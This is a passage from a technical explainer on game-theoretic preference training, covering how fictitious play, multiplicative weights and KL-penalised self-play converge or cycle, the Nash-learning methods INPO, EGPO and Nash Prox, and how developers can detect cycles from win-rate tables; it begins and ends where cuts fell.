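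The latest policy doesn't improve. It always plays a single option, so its exploitability is 0.4 in every round. But it changes less and less often. Just before round 10,000, the learner has played Rock 199 times in a row, so a developer who looked only at those rounds might think training had settled.

### How fast the average converges

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that fictitious play converges in every two-player zero-sum game, including every preference game. Her proof guarantees only that, with n options for each player, the exploitability of the average after t rounds falls at least as fast as a multiple of t^(−1/(2n−2)). For ten options this is t^(−1/18), so halving the bound takes 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that exploitability always falls at least as fast as a multiple of t^(−1/2), in which case halving the bound would take only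 four times as many rounds.

Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan refuted one form of this conjecture in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014). They used a game in which one player scores when both pick the same option, and broke every tie so as to slow convergence to t^(−1/n). In *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (2019), Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono proved Karlin's rate for such games when each player always breaks ties in the same order. In *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025), Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues proved the same rate for the rings of options described earlier, under any tie-breaking rule and even when some wins are larger than others.

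Wang then showed that ties aren't the only cause of slow convergence. In Wang's ten-option game, which has no ties after the first round, fictitious play still converges at a rate of only t^(−1/3). Nine of the options form three copies of rock-paper-scissors. Fictitious play stays in one copy for on the order of t^(2/3) rounds, then moves to the next. The payoffs between the copies cancel earlier progress, so the learner starts each visit almost from scratch.

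*Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) extends this to t^(−1/k) for every whole number k ≥ 2, using games with (k + 1)² − 5 options. With 76 options, the rate is t^(−1/8), and halving the exploitability takes about 256 times as many rounds. The games' payoff tables are skew-symmetric, so after rescaling they are valid tables of margins for a preference game. Therefore, no single power of t bounds the rate in all preference games, even without ties. But these games are specially built, and it is still unknown which properties of a game guarantee Karlin's rate.

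Continuous time again removes much of the difficulty. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) notes that Harris proved a rate of 1/T for continuous fictitious play. This rate follows from the exponential decay derived above, because steps of size 1/t at time t add up to about ln T by time T, and e^(−ln T) = 1/T.

Convergence here means that the exploitability of the average approaches zero. If a game has several equilibria, as Efron's dice do, the average may keep drifting among them. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) shows this first in a game where every option gives the same payoff. With a suitable tie-breaking rule, the average keeps moving between an even split of two options and a split of one third to two thirds. The paper then gives games in which no tie-breaking rule makes the average settle at one point.

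### Multiplicative weights

Multiplicative weights keeps a mixed policy and updates every option at once. If m(y) is the margin of option y over the current policy πₜ, the next policy is

πₜ₊₁(y) = πₜ(y) × e^(η m(y)) / Z.

Here η is the learning rate, and Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Options that beat the current policy become more likely and options that lose to it become less likely.

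Each update uses only the latest win rates, but the effects accumulate. If the starting policy is uniform, an option's probability after t rounds is proportional to exp(η × its total past margin). Fictitious play would choose the option with the highest total, and as η grows, multiplicative weights puts nearly all its probability on that option.

To see whether the policy approaches an equilibrium π\*, we can track the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between them, the sum of π\*(y) ln(π\*(y)/πₜ(y)) over all options. It is zero when the two policies are equal and grows without limit if πₜ neglects an option that π\* uses. Substituting the update gives

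KL(π\* ‖ πₜ₊₁) − KL(π\* ‖ πₜ) = ln Z − η M(π\*, πₜ).

If π\* uses every option, each option wins half the time against it, so M(π\*, πₜ) = 0 and the divergence changes by ln Z. Z is the average of e^(η m(y)) when y comes from πₜ. Since the exponential is convex, this average is at least e raised to the average of η m(y). The average margin is the margin of πₜ over itself, which is zero, so Z is at least 1. It equals 1 only if all options have the same margin, in which case πₜ is an equilibrium. If training starts from any other policy that uses every option, the divergence therefore grows in every round.

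A smaller learning rate slows this growth but can't reverse it. *On incremental deployability* (Avramopoulos, 2018) proves that the divergence after one update is a convex function of the learning rate η. In this case the function's slope is zero at η = 0, so any positive rate increases the divergence.

Here is the running example with η = 2.5, starting from the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Round | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability | KL divergence |
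|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.120 | 0.070 |
| 3 | 0.229 | 0.600 | 0.171 | 0.148 | 0.151 |
| 6 | 0.076 | 0.385 | 0.540 | 0.124 | 0.285 |
| 9 | 0.226 | 0.060 | 0.714 | 0.262 | 0.450 |
| 12 | 0.790 | 0.032 | 0.178 | 0.245 | 0.707 |

After 12 rounds, the policy again favours Rock, but it is much further from the equilibrium. Its exploitability rises and falls along the way, while the divergence only rises. The policy eventually approaches the edge of the set of policies, where at least one option has a probability near zero. The divergence can't level off before then, because ln Z stays above some positive minimum as long as the policy is not close to either the edge or the equilibrium.

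*Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) describes this movement to the edge, and the erratic behaviour there, as discouraging for games whose equilibrium uses every option. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) finds the same tendency when the updates are random.

In continuous time, the divergence stays constant and the policy circles the equilibrium at a fixed distance, as Lechon-Alonso and colleagues explain for the equivalent replicator equation from evolutionary game theory. Discrete steps turn this circle into an outward spiral. Hofbauer gives the general reason in *Game Dynamics*, which is that every step near the equilibrium, however small, multiplies the distance from it by a factor above 1. The same happens to the gradient learner in the disc game.

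Small steps alone don't guarantee that the latest policy converges. Partial steps toward the best response shrink the probability of every other option by the same proportion, which pulls the policy inwards. Multiplicative weights lacks this inward pull because it also raises the probability of options that are winning by less than the best response.

The average policy does better. Suppose the learner starts with equal probabilities for n options and trains for T rounds. No option's probability can exceed 1, which limits how far its total margin can grow. After taking logs of the update, we find that the exploitability of the average is at most (ln n + the sum of ln Z over all rounds)/(ηT). A standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, limits each ln Z to η²/8. The exploitability of the average is therefore at most

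ln n/(ηT) + η/8.

With a fixed η, this bound never falls below η/8. If the developer knows T in advance and sets η = √(8 ln n/T), the bound becomes √(ln n/(2T)). After 10,000 rounds, it is 0.007 with three options and 0.019 with 1,000 options. The bound depends on the number of options only through its logarithm, whereas fictitious play can converge much more slowly in larger games.

A fixed learning rate can also work in some games. Lazarsfeld and colleagues study gradient descent, a related method that adjusts probabilities by addition instead of multiplication. They prove that in rings of options, its average policy converges at a rate of 1/√T from almost all starting policies if the step is large enough. The latest policy keeps cycling, and the proof relies on the regularity of this cycle.

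### Reaching a Condorcet winner

In the game with four options, the fourth, W, beats Rock, Paper and Scissors with probability 0.6 each. Greedy self-play that starts from Rock never reaches W, but all three alternatives can.

Fictitious play picks W by the tenth round and keeps picking it. W gains a margin of 0.1 each round the learner plays something else, while the gains and losses of the other three largely cancel. The same eventually happens in any preference game with a Condorcet winner. The average must approach that winner because the winner is the only equilibrium, and once the average is close enough, the winner is the best response to it.

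Partial steps with α = 0.1 bring the mixture's exploitability below 0.1 after 15 rounds, and from then on W is the best response. With α = 0.5, the learner can instead enter a loop in which it adds each of the other options twice in a row. Exploitability then alternates between 0.229 and 0.114, both above W's margin of 0.1, so the learner never picks W.

With multiplicative weights, the term −η M(π\*, πₜ) is no longer zero, because W beats every policy that plays anything else. If W currently has probability w, this term equals −0.1η(1 − w), while ln Z is at most about 0.16η²(1 − w). So for any η up to 0.6, W's probability rises every round, as long as the starting policy gives W some probability. The latest policy itself then converges, so the outward spiral depends on the equilibrium being mixed.

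### Choosing between the latest policy and the average

A guarantee for the average policy doesn't apply to the final policy. In the 12-round multiplicative weights example, the average of the policies from rounds 0 to 11 plays Rock, Paper and Scissors with probabilities of about 0.27, 0.32 and 0.41, and has an exploitability of 0.036. The policy after round 12 has an exploitability of 0.245. A developer who keeps only the latest version gets almost none of the benefit of averaging.

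The average is three numbers when there are three options, but for a large neural network the simplest exact method is to store every version and pick one at random to answer each prompt. A network with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes, so 1,000 versions take up 14 terabytes. Fictitious play also needs the old versions during training, as opponents.

Averaging the parameters of past versions saves storage, but it doesn't average their behaviour. A network's output isn't a linear function of its parameters, so the average of a network that always plays Rock and one that always plays Paper could play Scissors. Averaging the versions' next-word probabilities also differs from picking one version at random for each response, because a response could begin in one version's manner and continue in another's.

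Another option is to train a second network to imitate the mixture of past versions. Wang notes that Heinrich and Silver extended fictitious play to neural networks in 2016. Their method trains one network to respond to opponents and another to copy the learner's past choices. This avoids storing every version, but it needs a record of past behaviour, and the second network may copy that behaviour imperfectly.

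Some methods aim to make the latest policy converge instead. Lazarsfeld and colleagues point to "optimistic" variants of multiplicative weights and gradient descent, which use recent win rates to predict the next ones. Another approach is to penalize distance from a reference policy.

### Do best-response loops predict other learning rules?

Since these methods behave so differently in the same game, the best-response graph may say little about a learner that doesn't follow it exactly. Marco Pangallo, Torsten Heinrich and J. Doyne Farmer tested this in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*. They generated 1,000 two-player games with 20 moves per player and independent random payoffs, and ran six learning rules from 100 random starting points in each game:

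- reinforcement learning, which repeats moves that paid better than expected
- fictitious play
- replicator dynamics, in small discrete steps
- experience-weighted attraction, which combines a move's past payoffs with those it would have earned and gradually forgets old results
- a noisy version of experience-weighted attraction, in which players see only one sampled move at a time
- level-k learning, in which players try to anticipate the opponent's next update

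A game's loop share is the fraction of the moves in its best-response loops and pure equilibria that belong to loops. A game with one pure equilibrium and one loop of two moves per player has a loop share of 2/3. When games were grouped by the number and lengths of their loops, loop share accounted for most of the variation between groups in how often each rule failed to converge (weighted R² above 0.75 for all six rules).

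The prediction was stronger in games with five moves, where R² exceeded 0.9, than in games with 50 moves, where it was above 0.6 in most cases. The researchers suggest that near-best responses can carry a learner out of a loop, especially in larger games. To test this, they replaced every best-response payoff with one and every other payoff with zero, which keeps the loops but removes near-best responses. R² was then close to 1 for every rule except fictitious play, which often converges to a mixed equilibrium.

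The result describes groups of games, and the loop share can't give the exact chance of convergence in a particular game. When a rule failed to converge, its path usually looked chaotic instead of following the best-response loop. For fictitious play, the researchers ran 5,000 rounds and counted a run as convergent if the probabilities of the most common moves varied little over the last fifth of the rounds. They report that other parameters and convergence tests changed the correlations only slightly.

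A more serious limit for preference games is that the main test used independent payoffs for the two players. In a preference game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so Robinson's theorem guarantees that the exploitability of the average strategy under fictitious play falls to zero, however many loops the game has. Noisy rock-paper-scissors has a loop share of 1, which would imply that fictitious play always fails, yet its average converges to the equilibrium. Pangallo and colleagues also varied how strongly the players' interests conflict, up to fully opposed payoffs, but in that test they compared the loop share only with how often experience-weighted attraction failed to converge. The two matched well, and both loops and failures to converge became more common as the conflict increased.

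## Penalising distance from a reference policy

Greedy self-play moves to a single option even when that option's lead is tiny. A penalty for leaving a fixed reference policy makes this jump smaller. In language-model training, the reference is usually the model before preference training. In noisy rock-paper-scissors, a strong enough penalty also stops the cycling, but with a weak one the three-step loop returns unless the learner also takes smaller steps.

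### The penalised best response

Let ρ be the reference policy and β the penalty strength. Against an opponent π, a policy μ now scores

P(μ ≻ π) − β KL(μ ‖ ρ).

The policy with the highest score is

ν(y) = ρ(y) × e^(P(y ≻ π)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, we can rewrite the score of any policy μ as β ln Z − β KL(μ ‖ ν). Only the second term depends on μ, and the divergence is zero only when μ equals ν.

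This penalised best response is mixed, because the exponential is never zero and so every option that the reference uses keeps some probability. If y's win rate against the opponent is 0.1 higher than z's, the formula multiplies the reference odds of y over z by e^(0.1/β), which is 2.7 for β = 0.1 and about 22,000 for β = 0.01. The response also changes smoothly, because a small change in the opponent changes each win rate, and therefore the odds, only a little. Tied options keep their reference odds, so the learner needs no tie-breaking rule.

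A policy that is its own penalised best response is a penalised equilibrium. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) identifies this with the quantal response equilibrium of game theory, in which players are more likely to choose better options but don't always choose the best one.

### A threshold in rock-paper-scissors

Suppose each winning option has a margin of m and the reference plays all three options equally. If the current policy plays Rock, Paper and Scissors with probabilities r, p and s, the new probabilities are proportional to e^(m(s − p)/β), e^(m(r − s)/β) and e^(m(p − r)/β). When r, p and s are equal, the new probabilities are equal too, so the equal mixture is the penalised equilibrium.

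To see whether nearby policies approach it, let a, b and c be the small deviations of r, p and s from one third. Since e^x is close to 1 + x for small x, the deviations after one round are approximately

(m/3β) × (c − b, a − c, b − a).

This map rotates the deviation by 90° and multiplies its length by m/(√3·β), so its eigenvalues are ±i·m/(√3·β). The deviation shrinks only if this factor is below 1, which requires β > m/√3, or about 0.231 when m = 0.4.

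The table follows two learners that start at Rock, one above the threshold and one well below it. Each policy is a list of the probabilities of Rock, Paper and Scissors.

| Round | Policy, β = 0.4 | Exploitability | Policy, β = 0.1 | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 0.400 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.245 / 0.665 / 0.090 | 0.168 | 0.018 / 0.982 / 0.000 | 0.385 |
| 2 | 0.173 / 0.359 / 0.468 | 0.074 | 0.000 / 0.022 / 0.977 | 0.382 |
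| 3 | 0.364 / 0.243 / 0.393 | 0.060 | 0.976 / 0.000 / 0.023 | 0.381 |
| 4 | 0.385 / 0.322 / 0.293 | 0.037 | 0.024 / 0.976 / 0.000 | 0.381 |
| 5 | 0.323 / 0.364 / 0.312 | 0.016 | 0.000 / 0.024 / 0.976 | 0.381 |
| 6 | 0.316 / 0.337 / 0.347 | 0.008 | 0.976 / 0.000 / 0.024 | 0.381 |

With β = 0.4, the policy spirals in towards the equal mixture. With β = 0.1, it settles into a loop close to the greedy one, except that each policy gives the other options a small probability. At β = 0.05, each policy in the loop plays its main option 99.97 per cent of the time, and as β tends to 0, the loop converges to playing only Rock, then only Paper, then only Scissors.

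Just below the threshold, with β = 0.2 and the same start, Rock is the most likely option in rounds 3, 7 and 11, so the policy completes a cycle about every four rounds. This fits the quarter turn in the calculation above and matches the loop of four in the disc game. A loop of three policies that are relabelled copies of one another first appears when β falls to about 0.129.

If the reference isn't uniform, the penalised equilibrium gives the options unequal probabilities r, p and s. The same calculation gives a threshold of 3m√(rps). This is highest when the three probabilities are equal, so β > m/√3 is enough for local stability with any reference that gives all three options positive probability.

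### Local stability is not enough

The threshold describes only policies near the equilibrium. A stronger condition, that β exceeds the largest margin M in the game, guarantees convergence from every start in any finite preference game. To prove this, let d be the sum of the absolute differences between two opponents' probabilities. Each option's win rates against the two opponents differ by at most M × d, so its exponents differ by at most M × d/β. The probabilities in the two responses then differ by at most M × d/β in total. When β > M, each round therefore brings any two policies closer together, and all policies approach the same equilibrium. In noisy rock-paper-scissors, the condition is β > 0.4.

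Without such a condition, a learner may keep cycling even when the penalised equilibrium is stable. One example is the game in which W beats Rock, Paper and Scissors with probability 0.6 each, with a reference policy that plays all four options equally often. When β = 0.03, the penalised equilibrium plays W 90 per cent of the time, and a learner that starts close to it converges to it. But a learner that starts at Rock follows almost the same loop as greedy self-play and never gives W more than a tiny probability.

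### Smaller steps

The learner can also move only part of the way towards the penalised best response. With step size η, the update is

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1 − ηβ) × ρ(y)^(ηβ) × e^(η P(y ≻ πₜ)).

Setting η = 1/β removes the current policy's direct contribution and gives the full penalised best response. Setting β = 0 gives multiplicative weights.

In rock-paper-scissors with a uniform reference, the eigenvalues at the equal mixture are now 1 − ηβ ± i·ηm/√3. Each round multiplies the squared distance from the mixture by

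1 − 2ηβ + η²(β² + m²/3).

The penalty's inward pull, 2ηβ, is proportional to η, while the outward push is proportional to η². A small enough step therefore lets the pull win, and the policy converges locally if

η < 2β/(β² + m²/3).

Substituting η = 1/β recovers the threshold β > m/√3. Full steps therefore converge only with a strong penalty, but small steps converge for any β above zero.

| β | Full step, 1/β | Largest stable step | Fastest step | Rounds to halve the distance |
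|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 1.88 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 4.29 | 2.14 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 3.16 | 1.58 | 8 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 1.79 | 0.90 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 740 |

These values are for m = 0.4. A weak penalty makes convergence possible but slow, because the policy circles the equilibrium many times as it approaches.

Zhou and colleagues speed this up by predicting the opponent. Their method, EGPO, takes a trial step, measures every option's win rate against the trial policy, then uses those win rates to take the real step from the original policy. In the same linear calculation with β = 0.01 and η = 3, the distance shrinks by 17 per cent per round and halves in about four rounds. However, each round needs two sets of win rates. Their proof for general games covers only much smaller steps, up to 1/(β + 2n + 1) for n options, or about 0.14 here.

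### A guarantee for every preference game

The step-size condition above comes from one game and applies only near its equilibrium. A lemma by Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, covers any preference game with finitely many options. If

η ≤ 4β/(1 + 4β²),

each exact update multiplies the KL divergence from the penalised equilibrium to the current policy by at most 1 − ηβ. The policy therefore converges from any start that uses the same options as the reference.

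The proof uses the fact that swapping two policies flips the sign of the margin between them. Because of this, if the learner responded to the policy it is about to adopt, the preferences would give it no net push towards or away from the equilibrium. The learner instead responds to its current policy, which introduces an error that depends on the step size. The condition on η keeps this error smaller than the penalty's pull.

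This guarantee requires smaller steps than rock-paper-scissors does. For β = 0.1 the lemma allows η up to 0.38, while the local limit for m = 0.4 is 3.16. The gap is partly because the lemma allows margins as large as 1/2. If the largest margin is m, the same proof permits steps up to β/(β² + m²), which is 0.59 in this example. Neither bound reaches the full step 1/β, so this argument can't show that full penalised best responses converge, even when β is large.

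Language-model training often uses step sizes far outside the range the guarantee covers. Nan and colleagues tested iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO), which trains a network to approximate this update, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With η of about 133 and β = 0.0025, the trained model won 53.7 per cent of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons judged by GPT-4o mini, compared with 34.8 per cent for the original model. With η about eight times larger and β a quarter as large, the trained model's win rate fell to 30.2 per cent.

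The lemma's limit for β = 0.0025 is about 0.01, so even the successful run used an η more than 10,000 times too high for the guarantee to apply. The network probably moved only part of the way to its target, since the researchers trained it for a single epoch per stage at a low learning rate. The lower win rate may come from the larger step, the weaker penalty or both. It doesn't indicate a preference cycle, because the training feedback came from a reward model that gives each response a single score, and ranking responses by score can't produce a cycle.

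All these convergence results also assume that the learner has access to every option's win rate. Nan and colleagues give an example in which learning from samples can fail. Response a always beats b, b always beats c, and a ties with c. The reference policy gives a and c each a probability of e^(−1/(4β)), which is about 1 in 72 billion when β = 0.01. INPO samples its comparisons from its own policy, so it usually draws only b, has nothing to compare b with, and can stay at the reference policy indefinitely. The number of samples it needs grows exponentially in 1/β.

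### What the penalty costs

A penalised equilibrium is generally not an equilibrium of the original game. The rock-paper-scissors example doesn't show this, because its uniform reference is already the original equilibrium. A reference that instead plays Rock, Paper and Scissors with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has an exploitability of 0.12.

| β | Penalised equilibrium | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
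| 0.4 | 0.422 / 0.383 / 0.196 | 0.090 |
| 0.22 | 0.370 / 0.408 / 0.222 | 0.059 |
| 0.1 | 0.329 / 0.395 / 0.276 | 0.026 |
| 0.01 | 0.330 / 0.341 / 0.329 | 0.004 |

With this reference, full steps are stable only when β is above about 0.22. A learner that takes full steps can therefore reduce exploitability only to about 0.059, roughly half that of the reference. Smaller steps stay stable with a weaker penalty, which makes the resulting policy less exploitable.

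The penalty also reduces how often the equilibrium policy plays a Condorcet winner. In the game with W and a uniform reference, the penalised equilibrium policy plays W e^(0.1/β) times as often as each other option. For β = 0.1, it plays W only 48 per cent of the time.

We can bound the exploitability of a penalised equilibrium π\* in any game. No policy scores higher against π\* than π\* itself does, and π\* scores at most 1/2. Always playing y incurs a penalty of β ln(1/ρ(y)), so y's win rate can exceed 1/2 by at most that amount. With a uniform reference over n options, exploitability is therefore at most β ln n. Zhou and colleagues use the same scale to approximate the original equilibrium, setting β = ε/(4 ln n) to bring the duality gap, which is twice the exploitability, down to ε.

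This bound may be of little use for language models. If the reference gives a 200-token response a probability of e^(−200), which is an average of e^(−1) per token, the bound for β = 0.01 is 2, but exploitability can't exceed 1/2.

### When the policy is a neural network

So far the learner has adjusted each option's probability directly. Training a neural network changes its parameters instead, and one parameter can affect the probabilities of many responses. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) analyses gradient training for this case. At each update, a judge compares two responses sampled from the current policy. The update then makes the winner more likely relative to the loser, with a correction, weighted by β, for how far the policy has already moved from the reference. Apart from scaling and clipping, this is the same as Online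 IPO, an existing method for training language models.

Their measure of progress is suboptimality, the amount by which a penalised best response outscores the current policy. They prove that it shrinks by at least a constant factor per step, up to an approximation error, if the gradients are exact and

βκ ≥ G².

G limits how far the policy can move for a given change in the parameters. The constant κ ensures that the gradient is large whenever suboptimality is large. Tiapkin and colleagues call this constant m, but it is unrelated to the margin m used above.

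The condition arises because the best response changes during training. Gradient descent normally approaches a fixed target, but here the policy is its own opponent, so each update changes the best score a response could achieve. This best score shifts by at most half the product of the policy's change and the policy's distance from its best response. That distance can be as large as a multiple of √(suboptimality/β), so a weaker penalty (smaller β) allows a larger shift, which can cancel the gradient step's progress. When the gradients come from sampled comparisons, noise in the update also shifts the best score, and the proof needs larger batches as training goes on.

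The condition can require a very strong penalty. For a table of three options with a uniform reference, it holds with the constants in the paper's appendix only if β is above about 13, which would keep the policy very close to the reference. Tiapkin and colleagues say it is unclear whether the condition is necessary or an artefact of their proof, and note that earlier work on a similar algorithm in a convex setting didn't need it. In noisy rock-paper-scissors with a uniform reference, the condition isn't necessary for local convergence. Near the equal mixture, their gradient step on a table of log-probabilities is the update from the previous calculation with a step one third as large, so it converges for any positive β if the step is small enough. A neural network could behave differently.

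They also ran rock-paper-scissors with deterministic wins, β = 0.01 and a reference policy that plays the three moves with probabilities 11/18, 1/3 and 1/18. Suboptimality rose and fell during training under Online IPO, EGPO and their own method, Nash Prox, though it was steadier under the last two. EGPO did better early in training, and Nash Prox did better later.

Such fluctuations can occur even when training converges. When β is small, suboptimality is close to exploitability except near the equilibrium. At a fixed distance from the equal mixture, exploitability varies by a factor of two depending on direction, so it can rise while the policy spirals inwards.

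### Adding a recent policy as an anchor

Nash Prox keeps the penalty for moving away from the reference policy and adds one for moving away from a recent version of the policy being trained. In the theoretical version, the learner holds the recent policy fixed and trains until it is close to the equilibrium of the game with both penalties. The resulting policy then replaces the recent one, and the next stage begins. If the penalties have strengths β and β′, each stage is equivalent to a game with a single penalty of strength β + β′ for moving away from a blend of the reference and recent policies.

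The stronger total penalty stabilises each stage without changing the final target. Once the policy stops changing, it matches its recent version, so the extra penalty is zero and only the penalty for distance from the reference remains. COMAL, a related method, penalises only distance from a periodically updated copy of the policy and is designed to find the equilibrium of the unpenalised game.

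In noisy rock-paper-scissors with a uniform reference, β = 0.01 and β′ = 0.1, the largest stable step within a stage rises from 0.37 to 3.4. Solving one stage exactly cuts a small deviation from the equal mixture to 39 per cent of its length. Tiapkin and colleagues prove convergence for their gradient method with this extra anchor for every positive β up to 1, without requiring βκ ≥ G². Their proof still assumes that the parameters can represent the necessary updates well, but allows for an error when they can't.

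For neural networks, Nash Prox uses a moving average of the network's parameters as the recent policy. It updates this average after every gradient step rather than at the end of each stage.

Tiapkin and colleagues first tested this on a synthetic game with 100 options, where preferences depend on a random 2 × 2 matrix that serves as the context. The log-odds of preferring one option to another are computed from this matrix and fixed random features of the two options. This can produce preferences that no single set of scores explains. A small neural network took the matrix as input and chose among the options, with β = 0.01, β′ = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy.

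Averaged over 25 runs, Nash Prox reached lower suboptimality than Online IPO, EGPO, Nash-MD and Online DPO. Online DPO, which assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, diverged. Updating the recent policy gradually also worked better than copying the current network into it at intervals. The paper describes the baselines' fluctuating suboptimality as direct evidence that a condition on β is necessary, but this claim goes further than the paper's caveat about its proof. The experiment used only one value of β, so it can't locate a threshold.

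In the language-model experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on example conversations and used the result as the reference. They then trained this model with each method on about 80,200 prompts, using a smaller Gemma model to compare responses. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model judged the results on held-out prompts. Each entry is the row model's win rate in per cent.

| | Reference | Online DPO | Online IPO | Nash Prox |
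|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | – | 6.7 | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Online DPO | 93.3 | – | 52.8 | 46.6 |
| Online IPO | 93.6 | 47.2 | – | 43.7 |
| Nash Prox | 94.3 | 53.4 | 56.3 | – |

The 99.9 per cent confidence intervals are about 1.7 points either way for comparisons between trained models, so Nash Prox's leads of 3.4 and 6.3 points over an even split are unlikely to be sampling noise. But the judge saw each pair in both orders, and the win rates exclude the roughly 40 per cent of comparisons in which its choice changed with the order. The researchers had also used the same judge to help choose each method's settings.

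Those settings make it hard to credit the extra anchor alone. The search selected β = 0.001 for Nash Prox and 0.01 for the other two methods. Since β′ was ten times β, Nash Prox's penalty weights totalled 0.011, almost the same as theirs, but most of that weight pulled towards a recent policy instead of the original model. Nash Prox could therefore move further from the reference over training. A run of Online IPO with the same weak penalty would help separate the effect of that freedom from any gain in stability, but the paper reports only each method's best configuration. The final models form no cycle, since Nash Prox beats Online DPO, Online DPO beats Online IPO, and all three beat the reference. The table compares only finished models, so it can't show whether any method cycled during training.

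## Recognising a cycle from win rates, and the evidence from game-playing agents

To notice a cycle in greedy self-play, a developer has to compare the newest version with versions from more than one round back, because each new version beats its immediate predecessor throughout the cycle. In noisy rock-paper-scissors, each version beats the previous one 90 per cent of the time, loses to the one from two rounds back 90 per cent of the time, and ties with the one from three rounds back, which is the same policy.

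### Ratings that climb around a loop

Elo ratings, used in chess, convert a win rate p into a lead of 400 × log₁₀(p/(1 − p)) points, so a win rate of 0.9 gives a lead of about 382. If the developer rates each version by adding its lead to its predecessor's rating, the rating rises by about 382 points a round and about 1,145 over a full loop, even though the loop ends at the policy it started from.

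| Rounds apart | Newer version's rating lead | Predicted win rate | Actual win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 382 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 763 | 98.8% | 10% |
| 3 | 1,145 | 99.9% | 50% |
| 4 | 1,527 | 99.98% | 90% |

Elo uses the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale, so odds multiply from one round to the next. If each version beats the previous one at odds of 9 to 1, the predicted odds are 81 to 1 against the version two rounds earlier and 729 to 1 against the version three rounds earlier.

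The false climb disappears if the developer plays all the versions against each other and fits one set of ratings to the results. Rock, Paper and Scissors each win half their games, so they get equal ratings. But the rating curve is then flat, just like the curve for a learner that has stopped changing.

Ratings can also fit badly when there is no cycle. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) considers three players who mix rock and scissors but never play paper. Its measure of intransitivity is slightly above zero for them, although their order of strength is consistent. For example, suppose one player always plays rock, a second plays rock and scissors equally often, and a third always plays scissors. In the noisy game, the first beats the second 70 per cent of the time, and the second beats the third 70 per cent of the time. Elo then predicts that the first beats the third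 84.5 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 90 per cent.

### Better measures and what they miss

A table of win rates between every pair of versions gives the most detail. If training keeps improving the policy, each version beats all the earlier ones. If training cycles, the win rate depends on how many rounds separate the two versions, so the table has stripes parallel to its diagonal.

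Comparing 100 versions at 200 games per pair takes 990,000 games, because there are 4,950 pairs. Saving fewer versions reduces the number of games but can hide the cycle. If the developer saves every third version in the running example, all the saved policies are identical and training seems to have settled. If the developer saves every second version, each one loses to the previous saved version 90 per cent of the time, so training seems to be making the policy worse. Saving versions at irregular intervals avoids both mistakes.

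The table covers only policies that training has already produced. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that an agent that looks dominated may belong to a cycle that is only partly visible. For example, someone who had seen only Rock and Paper would conclude that Paper was better overall.

A fixed pool of varied opponents needs fewer games, but the result depends on which opponents it contains. Against two copies of Rock and one of Paper, the learner's win rate repeats the sequence 37, 77, 37 per cent. Against equal numbers of Rock, Paper and Scissors, every version wins 50 per cent of the time, and so does the equilibrium policy. Win rates against this second pool therefore can't distinguish an unexploitable policy from one that loses to its best response 90 per cent of the time.

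To estimate exploitability, the developer can freeze a version and train a new opponent against it. This usually gives an underestimate, because a better-trained opponent might win more often. *DiffFP* (Karthikeyan and Pant, 2025) reports an example from a simulated car race. Two standard learning methods appeared to converge by this measure, yet cars trained with one often drove in circles and cars trained with the other often left the track. A competent opponent should beat such cars easily, so the opponents used in the test had probably learned too little.

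A developer can't identify a cycle from exploitability alone, even when its value is exact. Exploitability is 0.4 throughout the running example, but also for a learner that trains against a fixed Rock opponent and settles on Paper. A developer therefore needs both the exploitability estimate, to judge how badly a policy can lose, and the table, to see whether training is cycling.

### Cycle, forgetting or noise

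If each version beats its predecessor but the latest loses to an older one, those versions form a cycle of preferences, whatever the cause. The learner can lose to the older version simply because it no longer practises against that style of play. In rock-paper-scissors, no policy beats all the versions in the cycle. A chess program that has forgotten how to handle one opening is different, because a single policy can play several openings well.

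The developer can tell these cases apart by continuing training against a mixture of all the saved versions. If the new policy beats every one of them, a wider choice of opponents can stop the cycling. In the earlier game with a fourth option, W, this training leads to W. If no such policy emerges, the game may not contain one, or the learner may be too weak to find it.

Noise can also look like a cycle. Suppose 100 versions are equally strong and each pair plays 30 games. In about 210 of the 4,950 pairs, one side will win at least 70 per cent of the games by chance. If three equally strong versions play each other and each pair plays an odd number of games, the majority results form a cycle a quarter of the time. A second set of games reproduces such a cycle in the same direction only one time in eight, but nearly always reproduces a real cycle with large margins.

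Averaging win rates over all pairs of versions that are the same number of rounds apart also reduces noise. With 100 versions, there are 97 pairs three rounds apart. At 30 games per pair, the 95 per cent margin of error falls from about 18 percentage points for one pair to less than 2 for the average.

### Rock-paper-scissors with a short memory

Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, used such tables to compare ways of choosing opponents. In their game, two players play ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors, and the higher total score wins. Each player sees only the last three rounds. The researchers trained a neural network with each method, saved 100 versions of it, and played 30 games between each pair of versions.

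| Opponents during training | Pattern in the table |
|---|---|
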